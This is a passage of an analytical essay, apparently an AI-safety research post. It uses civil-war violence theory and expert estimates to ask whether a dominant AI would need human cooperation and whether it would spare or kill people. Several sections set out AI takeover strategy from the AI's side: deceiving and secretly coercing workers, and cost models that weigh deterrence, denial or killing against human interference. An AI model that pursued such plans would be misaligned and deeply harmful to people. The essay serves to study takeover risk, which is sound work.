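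The theory is most convincing when the ruler needs the people who refuse to cooperate. A general strike can bring down a government that depends on the strikers' taxes. But a government that wants a minority's land and has no use for its labour would lose nothing if that minority stopped work. The peace researcher Johan Galtung raised this problem in the 1980s and suggested that people in that position have to act through others whom the rulers depend on, such as sympathetic members of the dominant group.

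Rulers usually depend most on their own soldiers, police and officials. An army can kill villagers whose help it doesn't need, but it still needs soldiers to do the killing. This dependence is central to the political philosopher Hannah Arendt's *On Violence* (1970). She held that no government had ever rested on violence alone, since even a ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. She argued that masters could rule slaves who outnumbered them because the masters stood together. Arendt thought only robot soldiers "could change this fundamental ascendancy of power over violence", because they would eliminate the human factor and let one man destroy anyone he liked by pushing a button.

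Robot soldiers would let a ruler kill without relying on other people to do it, but they would not by themselves end his dependence on his victims. If he lived on their taxes, he would have as much reason as Ögedei to keep them alive. Trotha thought he could do without the Herero, but he could not act without his troops. An actor would have to be free of both kinds of dependence to destroy a population with no loss to itself and no risk of refusal. An AI might not meet this condition, since it might need people to keep it running.

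Rulers' need for human soldiers has sometimes given civilians decisive protection. In the Philippines in 1986, soldiers who changed sides or refused to attack crowds helped bring down Ferdinand Marcos. But rulers can usually find someone willing to carry out their orders. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities jailed him, and his army went in under other officers.

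Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* is about a battalion of middle-aged German policemen in occupied Poland. Before their first massacre, at Józefów in July 1942, the commander offered to excuse anyone who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted at once. More dropped out once the shooting began, but Browning estimates that at least 80 per cent went on killing until they had shot about 1,500 Jews. Those who refused did not save anyone, because enough others were willing to shoot.

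Perfectly obedient machine soldiers would also remove one source of violence. In Sierra Leone, much of the abuse seems to have come from fighters whose commanders could not or would not control them. Machines would not loot or rape unless ordered to, but civilians would be more exposed to whoever gave the orders.

### Cause or missing obstacle

Low dependence on a population does not by itself cause mass killing. It removes one reason against it, and how much this matters depends on what other reasons the actor has. Suppose an actor would gain G by destroying a population. Let V be the value to the actor of what those people supply while they are alive. Let C stand for everything else that counts against killing them, such as the effort, the reluctance of its own soldiers, the reaction of outsiders and any moral objections it has. It then has reason to kill them when

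G > V + C

An armed actor has reason to kill a group of civilians if what it gains by killing them (G) is greater than the value of what it needs from them (V) plus anything else it would lose by killing them (C). If G is 5, V is 8 and C is 2, the actor does better to leave them alone. If it stops needing them, V falls to zero and G is greater than C, so the actor now has reason to kill them even though its wish to do so has not grown. If C is 6, however, it still has no reason to kill them, and if G is zero it never will.

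Armed actors have killed large numbers of people while V was high. In November 1943 the SS shot about 42,000 Jewish prisoners in camps around Lublin in two days, although many of them were working for the German war effort. Himmler feared uprisings after revolts in other camps, and his government wanted to kill all Jews anyway. In other cases V is close to zero and the armed actor does not kill. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, supply India with nothing and have killed outsiders who landed there. India could easily overpower them, but it forbids anyone to approach the island. It has little to gain from the land, and its officials answer to courts and voters.

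The research on armed groups fits this account better than it fits the claim that low dependence is a cause. In Belarus, a greater need for labour reduced killing by an army already under orders to carry out reprisals. Foreign support made rebels more or less brutal depending on what came with it. Most of these studies cover actors already at war, for whom G was rarely zero, so they are poor evidence about an actor with no quarrel with the people it doesn't need.

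The need for civilians can restrain violence, so losing that need can have very large effects even when the motive for violence is weak. An actor with only a slight interest in people's land, or a slight fear of them, might leave them alone while they were useful and destroy them once they were not. It is hard to say how often this has happened. Historians have documented many massacres of people the killers had no use for, but nobody has made a comparable count of the weak populations that stronger neighbours did not need and left in peace.

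## The argument that a dominant AI loses this reason to discriminate

An armed group that kills informers as a warning has a reason to spare people who have not informed. A dominant AI, which no human force or rival AI could overpower, might not have this reason. The argument runs as follows:

1. Selective killing is worth its extra cost partly because it deters.
2. Deterrence is worth something only to an actor that wants compliance.
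3. A dominant AI wants no compliance from humans.
4. So a dominant AI lacks this reason to discriminate.

The argument concerns an AI that is already willing to kill, since an AI that would never kill anyone has no victims to choose.

### Support for the premises

The extra cost in premise 1 is mainly the effort of finding out who did what, which an army avoids by simply shelling a village. Kalyvas's theory explains why a group would accept it. The evidence that selective killing deters is moderate, and the evidence that indiscriminate killing can backfire is stronger. The word "partly" allows for other reasons to choose victims carefully, such as pity or the law. If selective killing deterred nobody, premise 1 would be false, but the conclusion would still hold, because armed groups would have been wrong to think they had this reason, and a well-informed AI would lack it whatever it wanted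 from people.

Premise 2 follows almost directly from Schelling's account of coercion. Threats work through people's choices, so they are useless to an actor that does not care what people choose. Compliance here includes abstention, such as staying at home and not interfering. If it meant only active help, premise 3 would be much easier to believe, but premise 2 would be false, because the British threatened Arabian tribes mainly to stop their raids. The argument therefore works only if compliance has the broad meaning throughout. An AI that needed no workers might still want people to leave its power stations alone, so showing that it would need no workers is not enough.

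Civil wars offer little direct evidence about premise 3. The premise is false if a dominant AI would depend on human labour or would want to frighten people out of interfering.

Even if all three premises are true, the argument has a small gap. Premise 2 is about wanting compliance from anyone, while premise 3 rules out wanting it only from humans, not from other AIs. An AI might kill humans to pressure another AI that cared about them, as a torturer might hurt a child to make her father talk. It would have to keep some humans alive so that the other AI still had something to lose, but it would have no reason to consider what each of them had done. The argument is valid if "deterrence" refers throughout to deterring humans.

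### What does not follow

Deterrence gives an armed group a reason to kill some people and a reason to spare others. An actor that stops caring about deterrence loses both reasons, but losing them does not in itself give it a reason to kill everyone.

Suppose an army has caught five informers in a village of a thousand people and sent them to a distant prison, where they can do no more harm. If the army shoots them, it does so to warn the village. An army that had no interest in deterring anyone could leave them alive in prison.

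Now suppose the army also wants the site of the village for an airfield, and the quickest way to clear it is to shell it without warning. If the army needs people in the surrounding villages to keep quiet, it has a reason not to shell the village, because those people would learn that keeping quiet protects nobody. If it doesn't care what they do, this reason disappears and all thousand villagers may die. Removing the deterrent motive could therefore reduce deaths from five to none or raise them to a thousand, depending on what else the army wants.

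A dominant AI that had no wish to deter people would have no use for public executions or notices pinned to bodies. Someone who had defied it would be in no more danger than anyone else, unless it wanted to stop that person in particular. For an AI that wanted nothing from people, V would be zero, so the inequality G > V + C would reduce to whether its gain from their deaths (G) exceeded the other considerations against killing them (C).

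### The absence of a rival

Dominance also matters in a way that doesn't depend on premise 3. In a civil war, people whom an army attacks indiscriminately can often go over to the rebels for protection, which gives the army a strong reason to be careful. Nobody could protect people from a dominant AI, so they could not punish it for indiscriminate violence by changing sides, even if it did want their compliance.

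An AI that wanted compliance would still have some reason to discriminate, because people who expect to die whatever they do have no reason to obey. But it could make many more mistakes and still deter disobedience. The condition for deterrence is still (p − q)L > b, where p and q are now the risks of death for people who disobey and obey the AI, and b is the gain from disobeying. Suppose that p is 0.20, q is 0.15 and L is 100 as before, so (p − q)L is 5. The threat would fail if a rival rewarded disobedience and b were, say, 10, but it would work if there were no rival and disobedience brought only a day's rest, for which b might be 3.

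In this invented example, where p is 0.20 and a rival offers 10, the AI would have to keep the risk to obedient people below 10 per cent. Without the rival, it could let that risk rise to almost 17 per cent and still deter disobedience.

A dominant AI would be in much the same position as a dictator with no organised opposition, whose violence can be as arbitrary as it was in China's Anti-Rightist Campaign. The comparison is imperfect, because every dictator has depended on other people.

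### Why an AI might kill people

Researchers who disagree about whether an AI takeover would kill people have mostly discussed other motives. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building AI far more capable than humans. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would destroy them because it could use the energy in living things and in the sun. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that when such AIs use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

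Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks an AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to watch them all closely enough to prevent this. He later stressed that the post is only about an indifferent AI and is not an argument that an AI would be indifferent.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a widely used method of training AI systems on human feedback, replied under Soares's post. He thought the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths was closer to 50 per cent than to 99 per cent. By his estimate, killing people would increase an AI's resources by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion, so even a slight preference for or against human survival would outweigh that gain.

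Christiano considered three other motives more likely than indifference. AI systems at war with one another might seize what people need to live, because a lead of a few days could decide the war. Weak AI systems might kill many people while taking over. Or an AI might have aims that conflict with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre.

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a similar list in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He argues that killing people might help an AI take or keep power. Once in power, it might expand its industry until the Earth was uninhabitable, for instance by boiling the oceans. It might also want people dead, or want to change them so much that it would in effect be killing them, though he thinks this is unlikely.

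Few of these motives rely on punishing some people to warn others:

| Motive | People at risk | Does it rely on warning other people? |
|---|---|---|
| Using the Earth or the sun for energy and materials | Everyone who needs them to live | No |
| Stopping people from building a rival AI | Anyone who might help to build one | No |
| Winning a war against another AI | Anyone whose resources would help | No |
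| Taking power by destroying people's ability to resist | As many as the AI finds useful to kill | No |
| Taking power by threats | People who refuse to back down | Yes |
| Wanting people dead or changed | Depends on what the AI wants | No |

The exception is Christiano's claim that weak AI systems "may make and carry out threats in order to get humans to back down". An AI that did this would want compliance, so it would have a reason to spare those who gave in. This fits the argument, because such systems are not yet dominant and still need people to give way. Christiano thought that a very powerful AI would gain almost nothing by killing people to win a conflict, because it could protect itself from them using very few resources.

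Greenblatt also mentions threats once, among some speculative reasons why an AI might want to harm humans. The AI might be carrying out its own threat or one that another system had paid it to carry out. He is discussing dealings with aliens and other distant beings, so the target of the threat would presumably be a being that cared about humans, rather than other humans. This is similar to the case of the AI that kills humans to put pressure on another AI.

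Christiano's worry about war between AI systems also shows that a rival does not always protect people. In a civil war, a second armed group may shelter civilians because it wants their help. Two AIs that wanted nothing from people would have no reason to compete for their loyalty. People might then be in more danger than under a single dominant AI, because each side would risk losing the war if it slowed down for their sake.

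### Whether human coups are a good comparison

An exchange in the comments on Greenblatt's essay comes closer to the argument about compliance. Greenblatt had said that human coups usually kill only a small share of a country's people, which made him expect fewer deaths from an AI takeover. Two commenters replied that coup leaders hold back because they want people to rule over, which an AI would not want.

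Greenblatt answered that rulers of countries whose wealth comes mostly from minerals need very few of their citizens. He still thought that coups were surprisingly bloodless, and that avoiding bloodshed was often the best strategy for those seizing power. Another commenter objected that these rulers have to sell their minerals abroad, and that mass murder would bring sanctions. Sanctions would not deter an AI that had no need to trade.

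The commenters are right that an AI might not need subjects, but it could have other reasons to prefer a bloodless coup. Killing large numbers of people can provoke resistance, and Greenblatt argues that an AI gradually gaining power would do better to avoid this. He also suggests that it might spare people to keep human allies for a transitional period. Both reasons apply mainly before the AI is dominant, because afterwards nobody could resist it effectively and it would no longer need allies.

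Greenblatt, however, expects a less powerful AI to kill a larger share of people during a takeover, because it would otherwise find it harder to secure its position. An AI that had to rely on threats might therefore have a reason to spare people who gave in and a strong reason to kill many others.

### Estimates of how many people would die

Soares, Christiano and Greenblatt have all given estimates, but of different things. Soares is the most pessimistic. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he wrote with several colleagues at MIRI, states that human extinction is "the expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. In October 2026 he put the odds that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*).

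Christiano's recent estimates are mostly of the chance of a takeover, not of how many people one would kill. In September 2026, in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. Two months later, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he said the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent.

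In a lecture in Toronto that month, he gave a higher probability of takeover if companies developed AI as fast as possible. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying that a takeover within three years would then be "something like a coin flip". He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during or soon after a takeover. He had used the same words about billions of deaths in his reply to Soares, so his view of how deadly a takeover would be seems to have changed little.

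Greenblatt's figures all assume that a takeover has happened. In his essay, he put the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent and expected about half of all people to die on average. In a later comment on it, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from 25 to about 35 per cent. He also put the chance of something close to extinction at about 25 per cent, up from 15 per cent if he meant extinction caused by industrial expansion, as the context suggests.

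These numbers are rough. In an earlier comment under Soares's post, Greenblatt gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people after a takeover. He later lowered this estimate to about 20 per cent.

Greenblatt's average death toll of half of humanity combines a one-in-four chance that everyone dies with an average toll of about 35 per cent in the remaining cases. It does not mean that an AI would pick out half of humanity to kill. Most of the causes he considers would kill people because of where they were or how the AI took power, regardless of what they had done.

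### Reasons to spare people

An AI might keep people alive for reasons unrelated to deterrence. Greenblatt estimates that doing so would probably delay its industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so very slight concern for humans might be enough. Other beings might also reward the AI for sparing people. These could be aliens it expected to meet, or beings it could never contact but whose behaviour it could predict, which is called acausal trade. In his later comments, Greenblatt gave about a 35 per cent chance that an AI would care enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive. He gave about a 75 per cent chance that trade would give it enough reason to do so, provided that the AI cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome.

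Soares thinks making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as giving it the right goals altogether. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay objected that slight concern might achieve nothing. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than setting aside one per cent for apples. In the same way, an AI that valued people a little might prefer an extra galaxy to them, even if that galaxy were only a billionth of what it could have.

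Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of concern, a willingness to give up a small share of whatever one has. He pointed out that most people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. This example shows that such concern is possible, but it is weaker evidence that an AI would have it. Greenblatt concedes that very slight concern would probably not stop an AI from killing people if killing them helped it take power.

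When an armed group uses selective violence to deter disobedience, a villager can make herself safer by obeying. An AI that spared humans because it cared about them slightly, or because someone offered it something in exchange, would have little reason to check whether a particular person had obeyed. People would not have to obey to be safe, but obeying would not help them if the AI had no such reason to spare them.

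## Whether a dominant AI would need human cooperation

A dominant AI might still need people even though nobody can overpower it, just as a king whom no one can depose still needs farmers. If it needed people to work for it, the premise that it wants no compliance from humans would be false.

How much active help an AI would need depends on how far machines had replaced people. An AI still gaining power would need a lot. Later, an AI might dominate the world while people still ran the mines, power stations and factories it depended on. Or its machines might maintain and reproduce themselves, so that it needed no active help, though it might still want people not to interfere.

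### An AI that is still gaining power

AI systems run on chips in data centres, which use large amounts of electricity. People make the chips, build the data centres and keep the power stations working. An AI trying to take control would need these people to continue, and would need anyone who discovered its plans to keep quiet.

A dominant AI could probably get most of the human help it needed without threats. People already supply AI companies with chips and electricity because the companies pay for them, and suppliers would have no reason to stop if they didn't know what the AI was planning. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, wrote in a January 2026 post on self-sufficient AI that AI systems might manipulate or coerce some people into building what the systems needed, perhaps in secret.

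Coercion at this stage would be much like coercion by rebels, because people the AI threatened could turn to rival governments for protection. The AI would therefore need to find out who had informed on it and reassure those who had not. But an AI that relied on secrecy would reveal itself if it pinned notices to bodies, as the Vietcong did, so payment and deception would probably be more useful than public killing.

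### An AI that relies on human-run industry

Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated how many people this would take. She guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them.

The workers a dominant AI would need are about 1 per cent of the world's population or less. Those workers need other people to feed, house and train them, so the AI would have reason to keep more people alive than it employed. It might still have no use for most of humanity. Its need for workers would protect other people mainly if killing them made the workers lose hope for their own safety or refuse to keep working.

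An AI could watch its workers through cameras and tell them exactly what to do through earpieces. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything that people do, though he hopes people would refuse. He doubts that a few thousand workers would be enough, because the tasks that machines can't do are spread around the world and need people on site, at a mine in Chile for example. *The Industrial Explosion*, an online essay on automated industry, estimates that AI-directed human labour could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. If so, people would be very valuable to an AI before robots could replace them.

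Threats extract some kinds of work better than others. A camera can show whether a man is carrying boxes, so an AI could punish him for stopping. But much of the skill in making advanced chips is knowledge that engineers have never written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. An engineer working under threat could let a machine keep producing faulty chips and claim not to know why. An AI would probably have to pay or persuade her to get her best work.

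Cotra expects this advantage to shrink. Companies have a strong financial reason to train AI systems in these skills, and she thinks the systems will also get better at learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error.

### Why killing everyone too soon could be suicidal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, has written that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replies in a post that in a world like today's, the AI would probably doom itself too by killing everyone. The electricity grid has many parts that people repair and replace. GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, last about five to seven years, and making new ones involves one of the most complicated supply chains ever created.

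One objection is that a very capable AI could work out how to do all this itself. AI Impacts answers that it could not be sure of succeeding without practice, and that people would notice an AI making chips or running a power grid much more easily than they would detect it lying about its goals. Another objection is that the AI could enslave or persuade the people whose skills it lacked, but it would then need the cooperation of all the relevant experts, who live in many countries.

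An AI might also not care whether it survived. AI Impacts points out that the usual argument for expecting an AI to kill everyone assumes that it has long-term goals, which it would have to survive to pursue. AI Impacts concedes that some humans commit murder and then suicide, so an AI might conceivably do something similar.

A commenter fairly criticized the post for never seriously trying to solve these problems from the AI's point of view, and so missing obvious ways to reduce them. For example, an AI might use the equipment people had left behind while it learned to make its own. But its robots would be wearing out in the meantime, and a cautious AI would have little reason to take that risk if it could wait.

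Cotra likewise argues that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, or they would die too. An AI that meant to outlive humanity would therefore need robots or other machinery to do the physical work that people do now. A whole industrial system would be hard to build in secret, but an AI might not need to hide it. Automated mines and factories would be profitable, so companies might build most of the system themselves. The AI could also keep the people it needed until it could replace them, so the risk of dooming itself is a strong reason to delay killing people but not a reason to spare them permanently.

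### What people could offer a self-sufficient AI

Cotra calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The systems would need to control the machines that mine materials, make chips, generate power and repair one another. She also describes a much later stage when people would be "worse than useless" for achieving any physical goal.

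Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, questions whether people would become useless to a powerful AI so easily. Those who expect such an AI to take what it wants often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace replies that ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, and that people can't force them to do it. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if they accepted sugar. She guesses that they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 a day, much less than a human cleaner would charge.

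Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want or what they would give in return, whereas an AI could tell people both. She adds that even someone with no skills can offer to move out of the way, which may be better for both sides than a fight. That would be cooperation by not interfering rather than by actively helping. She concedes that AI systems will probably at some point be able to do everything humans do, and that people would then be less useful to them than ants could be to us.

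Being able to trade does not make trade worthwhile. People can communicate with dogs and horses well enough to get work out of them, but they breed and train these animals rather than bargain with them. Demand for the work can also disappear. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, writes that horses worked fields and carried cavalry until engines made them unnecessary.

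Comparative advantage gives economists a reason to expect trade between unequal parties. Someone who is better at everything can still gain by leaving some tasks to others, because time spent on one task is time taken from another. The weaker party can therefore earn something, but not necessarily enough to live on. The principle is also less helpful to them if the stronger party can build more workers.

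Suppose keeping a person alive takes resources worth 10 a day and she produces goods worth 12. Employing her is better for an AI than leaving the resources unused. But if the AI could use the same resources to run a machine that produced goods worth 30, it would give up 18 a day by employing her instead. Some workers might also sabotage their employer, which would make hiring people even less attractive.

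Binder's figures suggest that machines could become cheap enough to replace human labour. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. The comparison uses present-day wages, and people might work for much less if the alternative were death, but they would still need enough food and land to survive.

### How automation could end the dependence without a takeover

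People might make themselves unnecessary before any AI tried to take power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Voters and consumers deliberately influence these institutions, which also need people's work and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. For over a century, about 60 per cent of US national income has gone to workers.

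Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials. If AI systems did most of the work, taxes on their output could replace taxes on wages. Automated forces would not refuse orders, and a government that used them would have less reason to fear a mutiny or an uprising. AI systems could also draft laws and run much of the administration. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which can give their citizens less attention.

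Kulveit and colleagues don't assume that anyone plans for humans to lose influence. A company that kept people in charge might lose business to one that didn't, and a country might likewise fear falling behind its rivals. They point out that even the worst governments of the past eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. They think a fully automated state might not have this limit, and that the loss of human influence could plausibly end in extinction.

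The argument is more convincing as an account of how V, the value of what people supply, could fall to zero than as a prediction that people would die, because governments could keep supporting citizens they didn't need. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted AI progress while people gradually lose power. That assumption may not hold if the same changes disrupt the economy that AI development depends on.

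A small group of people could also use automation to take power deliberately. Tom Davidson and colleagues, in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), argue that AI could do the work of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation coup leaders have always needed, much as Arendt feared that robot soldiers would. A commenter on their work warns that such leaders would have to trust their AI systems and would have few people left to keep them in check, which might make it very easy for the systems to seize power for themselves.

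An AI might become dominant in a world where machines already did nearly all the work. It would then rely on human-run industry only briefly, or not at all.

### Robots and factories in late 2026

Industry still depends heavily on people. More than five million industrial robots now work in factories, a record, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). But people greatly outnumber them. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) reported in *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026) that Western Europe had 267 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2024, and Asia had 131. Even South Korea, with 1,220 by the IFR's count, has about eight manufacturing employees for each robot.

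These figures are only a rough guide to how much industry depends on people. One robot may do the work of several workers, and a factory with very few workers may still be unable to run without them. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and hire people to do the rest. A factory run this way would still stop if nobody came to unload the lorries or repair the machines.

Humanoid robots could in principle take over these leftover tasks, since they can use spaces and tools designed for people. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. Most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, because the robots could do little useful work. That seems to have changed only slightly. *Humanoid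 robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that shipments quadrupled this year but most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms. Some are going to car factories, although experts quoted in The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) doubt they will deliver the promised efficiency gains.

People also have to build the robots. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. These numbers don't include the people who mine the materials and make the parts. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If robot makers bought all the reducers the world currently produces, they could make about 500,000 humanoids a year.

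Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million robots a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. They assume human engineers and workers would run the expansion. Robots that could help build other robots would speed it up, but only after manufacturers had made a large number of them.

### Forecasts of self-sustaining machine industry

A robot population could grow on its own if robots built new ones faster than the old ones wore out. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) expresses this as a ratio, the number of new robots that each existing robot adds in a year divided by the share of robots that go out of use in a year. The population can sustain its own growth when the ratio is above 1. If robots lasted five years on average, about a fifth would go out of use each year, so each would have to add more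 than a fifth of a new robot a year.

Zaccone and colleagues have no production data for the ratio's numerator, because robots that build robots in this way are still hypothetical. Their estimate of when humanoids might outnumber people varies greatly with the assumptions. Even past the threshold, robots might still need people to supply power or chips.

Binder asks how fast a fully automated economy could grow once AI could do all human cognitive work. He uses 2017 US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. Today, building more factories has limited use without people to staff them, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. An economy that could manufacture its own workers could put nearly everything into expansion, and Binder calculates that its output would double roughly every year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that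 the robot population might double within months.

Binder expects the early stages to be slower, with the economy's total production taking several years to double, and he thinks factories might hire more people during the initial boom. He also argues that a few tasks that only people could do would not hold growth back for long. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. Such an economy would still need people, so rapid growth is not evidence that an AI could survive without them.

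These calculations don't establish when self-sustaining industry will begin. In her January post, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 per cent.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about whether robots are limited more by their minds or their bodies. Cotra thinks it is their minds, so she expects progress in AI to make robots much more useful. Lee thinks that robots' hands are much worse than human ones, and that a machine that breaks down every week will not replace a human body that can work for decades. Six years ago he visited a company whose delivery robots already worked well, but they are still not everywhere. AI's rapid progress at cognitive work supports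 Cotra's position, but there is much less evidence that cheap, durable bodies will arrive as quickly. Both say that the number and quality of humanoid robots over the next few years could change their views.

### A promise of safety that expires

Kalyvas's logic could apply to an AI as long as it needed active help from people who could refuse. The AI would then have reason to find out who was refusing and leave the others alone. Its need for active help would stop giving it this reason once machines could do the work as well and as cheaply.

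The protection that comes from being useful to an AI would probably lapse for some people long before others. An AI might stop needing office workers while it still needed miners and chip engineers. Cotra expects a period when nobody is sure whether the few people still working are replaceable. She also warns that once an AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough. Almost everyone else would by then have lost that protection.

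People who saw this coming would have reason to distrust an AI that promised to keep them safe if they worked for it. Let s be the chance that the AI later kills the people it no longer needs, including those who obeyed. As before, p is the risk of death for someone who disobeys now, q is the risk for someone who obeys, and L is the loss from being killed. Only people who survive the first danger face the second, so the threat now deters disobedience when

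(p − q)(1 − s)L > b

With p = 0.20, q = 0.02, L = 100 and a gain from disobeying (b) of 10, the later danger can make the threat fail:

| Chance of being killed later (s) | Total risk if she obeys | Total risk if she disobeys | (p − q)(1 − s)L | Does the threat work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 18 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 9 | No |

This treats a death tomorrow and a death in ten years as equally bad. Someone who valued the years in between would have more reason to obey than the table suggests.

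Workers might also be building the machines that would replace them. If enough of them refused, they might prevent the later danger, but one person's refusal would usually make almost no difference. Each might therefore obey, even though all would be safer if nobody did. A few engineers with rare skills might have more influence, which would give an AI a strong reason to learn those skills early.

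An armed group can make its promises more believable by keeping them publicly. This would work less well for an AI, because sparing useful workers is poor evidence that it would spare useless ones. People could not enforce an agreement against an AI that nobody could overpower. Paying workers in advance would avoid part of the problem, since they could enjoy the money whatever happened later, but it would not make them safe. An AI that did intend to spare everyone would be just as hard to believe.

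## Whether a dominant AI would still want to deter interference

An AI that needed no help from people might still want them to leave it alone. Nobody could overpower a dominant AI, but people might be able to cut its power lines, destroy its chips or build another AI to compete with it. Similarly, governments want to discourage burglars even though burglars could never overthrow the state.

The strongest objection to the argument that a dominant AI would lack the deterrent reason to discriminate is that the AI would still want humans to comply by leaving it alone. People who could sabotage it would have to choose not to, and threats can influence that choice with little effort. If people knew that the AI would find and kill anyone who cut a power line, it would not need a guard on every line. But the threat would work only if the AI spared those who left the lines alone. The AI would then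 have the same reason to choose its victims carefully as the Vietcong had, even if it never needed anyone to feed it or carry a message.

The objection applies no matter how self-sufficient the AI is, but it assumes that people can do enough damage for the AI to care and that threats prevent that damage better than the alternatives. An AI could want its power lines intact without caring whether people chose to leave them alone or couldn't reach them.

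### When threats cost less than prevention

Suppose the AI compares policies by their expected cost, K + rD, where K is the cost of running the policy, r is the chance that serious interference happens anyway, and D is the damage it would do. Doing nothing has a K of 0 and might have an r of 0.001. Deterrence, which requires investigations and punishments, might have a K of 10 and an r of 0.0001. Non-lethal denial means keeping people from the means to interfere, for instance by guarding data centres and controlling every chip factory. It might have a K of 50 and an r of 0.000001.

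| Damage (D) | Doing nothing | Deterrence | Non-lethal denial | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 10.1 | 50.0 | Doing nothing |
| 100,000 | 100 | 20 | 50.1 | Deterrence |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 110 | 51 | Non-lethal denial |

With these invented numbers, deterrence is the cheapest policy only when D is between about 11,000 and 404,000. Below that range, the damage isn't worth preventing. Above it, denial is cheaper because even the small risk that remains under deterrence costs more than guards and locks. The range would shrink if denial cost less. If denial cost 15 instead of 50, the upper limit would fall to about 51,000, and if it cost 11, deterrence would never be the cheapest policy.

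Governments rely mainly on punishment to discourage shoplifting but keep plutonium under guard, and an AI could also use different policies for different kinds of interference. An AI with plenty of spare power lines might ignore a severed one but punish people who burned down a chip factory. It could lose nearly everything to a rival superintelligence, so it would probably want to make building one impossible.

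Threats also work least well against people trying to build a rival AI. A saboteur who destroys a factory still has to fear punishment afterwards, but a rival AI might be strong enough to protect the people who built it. Denying them the means to build one could be fairly easy, because an AI that ran the world's chip factories for its own purposes would already control the supply of new chips. It would still have to deal with the chips people already owned.

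The AI would also have to estimate r and could get it wrong. If the chance of interference under deterrence were really 0.001, the cost at D = 100,000 would be 110 instead of 20. That chance is hard to estimate because it depends on what billions of people believe and want, whereas the AI could test its own locks and guards. A cautious AI might therefore prefer denial even where deterrence appeared to have the lower cost.

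Denial can be harsh without killing anyone. Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research mention that an AI might ruin the Earth's surface but keep people alive in a shelter, where they would presumably have little chance to interfere. Killing everyone would also bring r close to zero, and the formula rules this out only if the AI counts the deaths as a loss or has some other reason to avoid them.

### Finding offenders and explaining the rule

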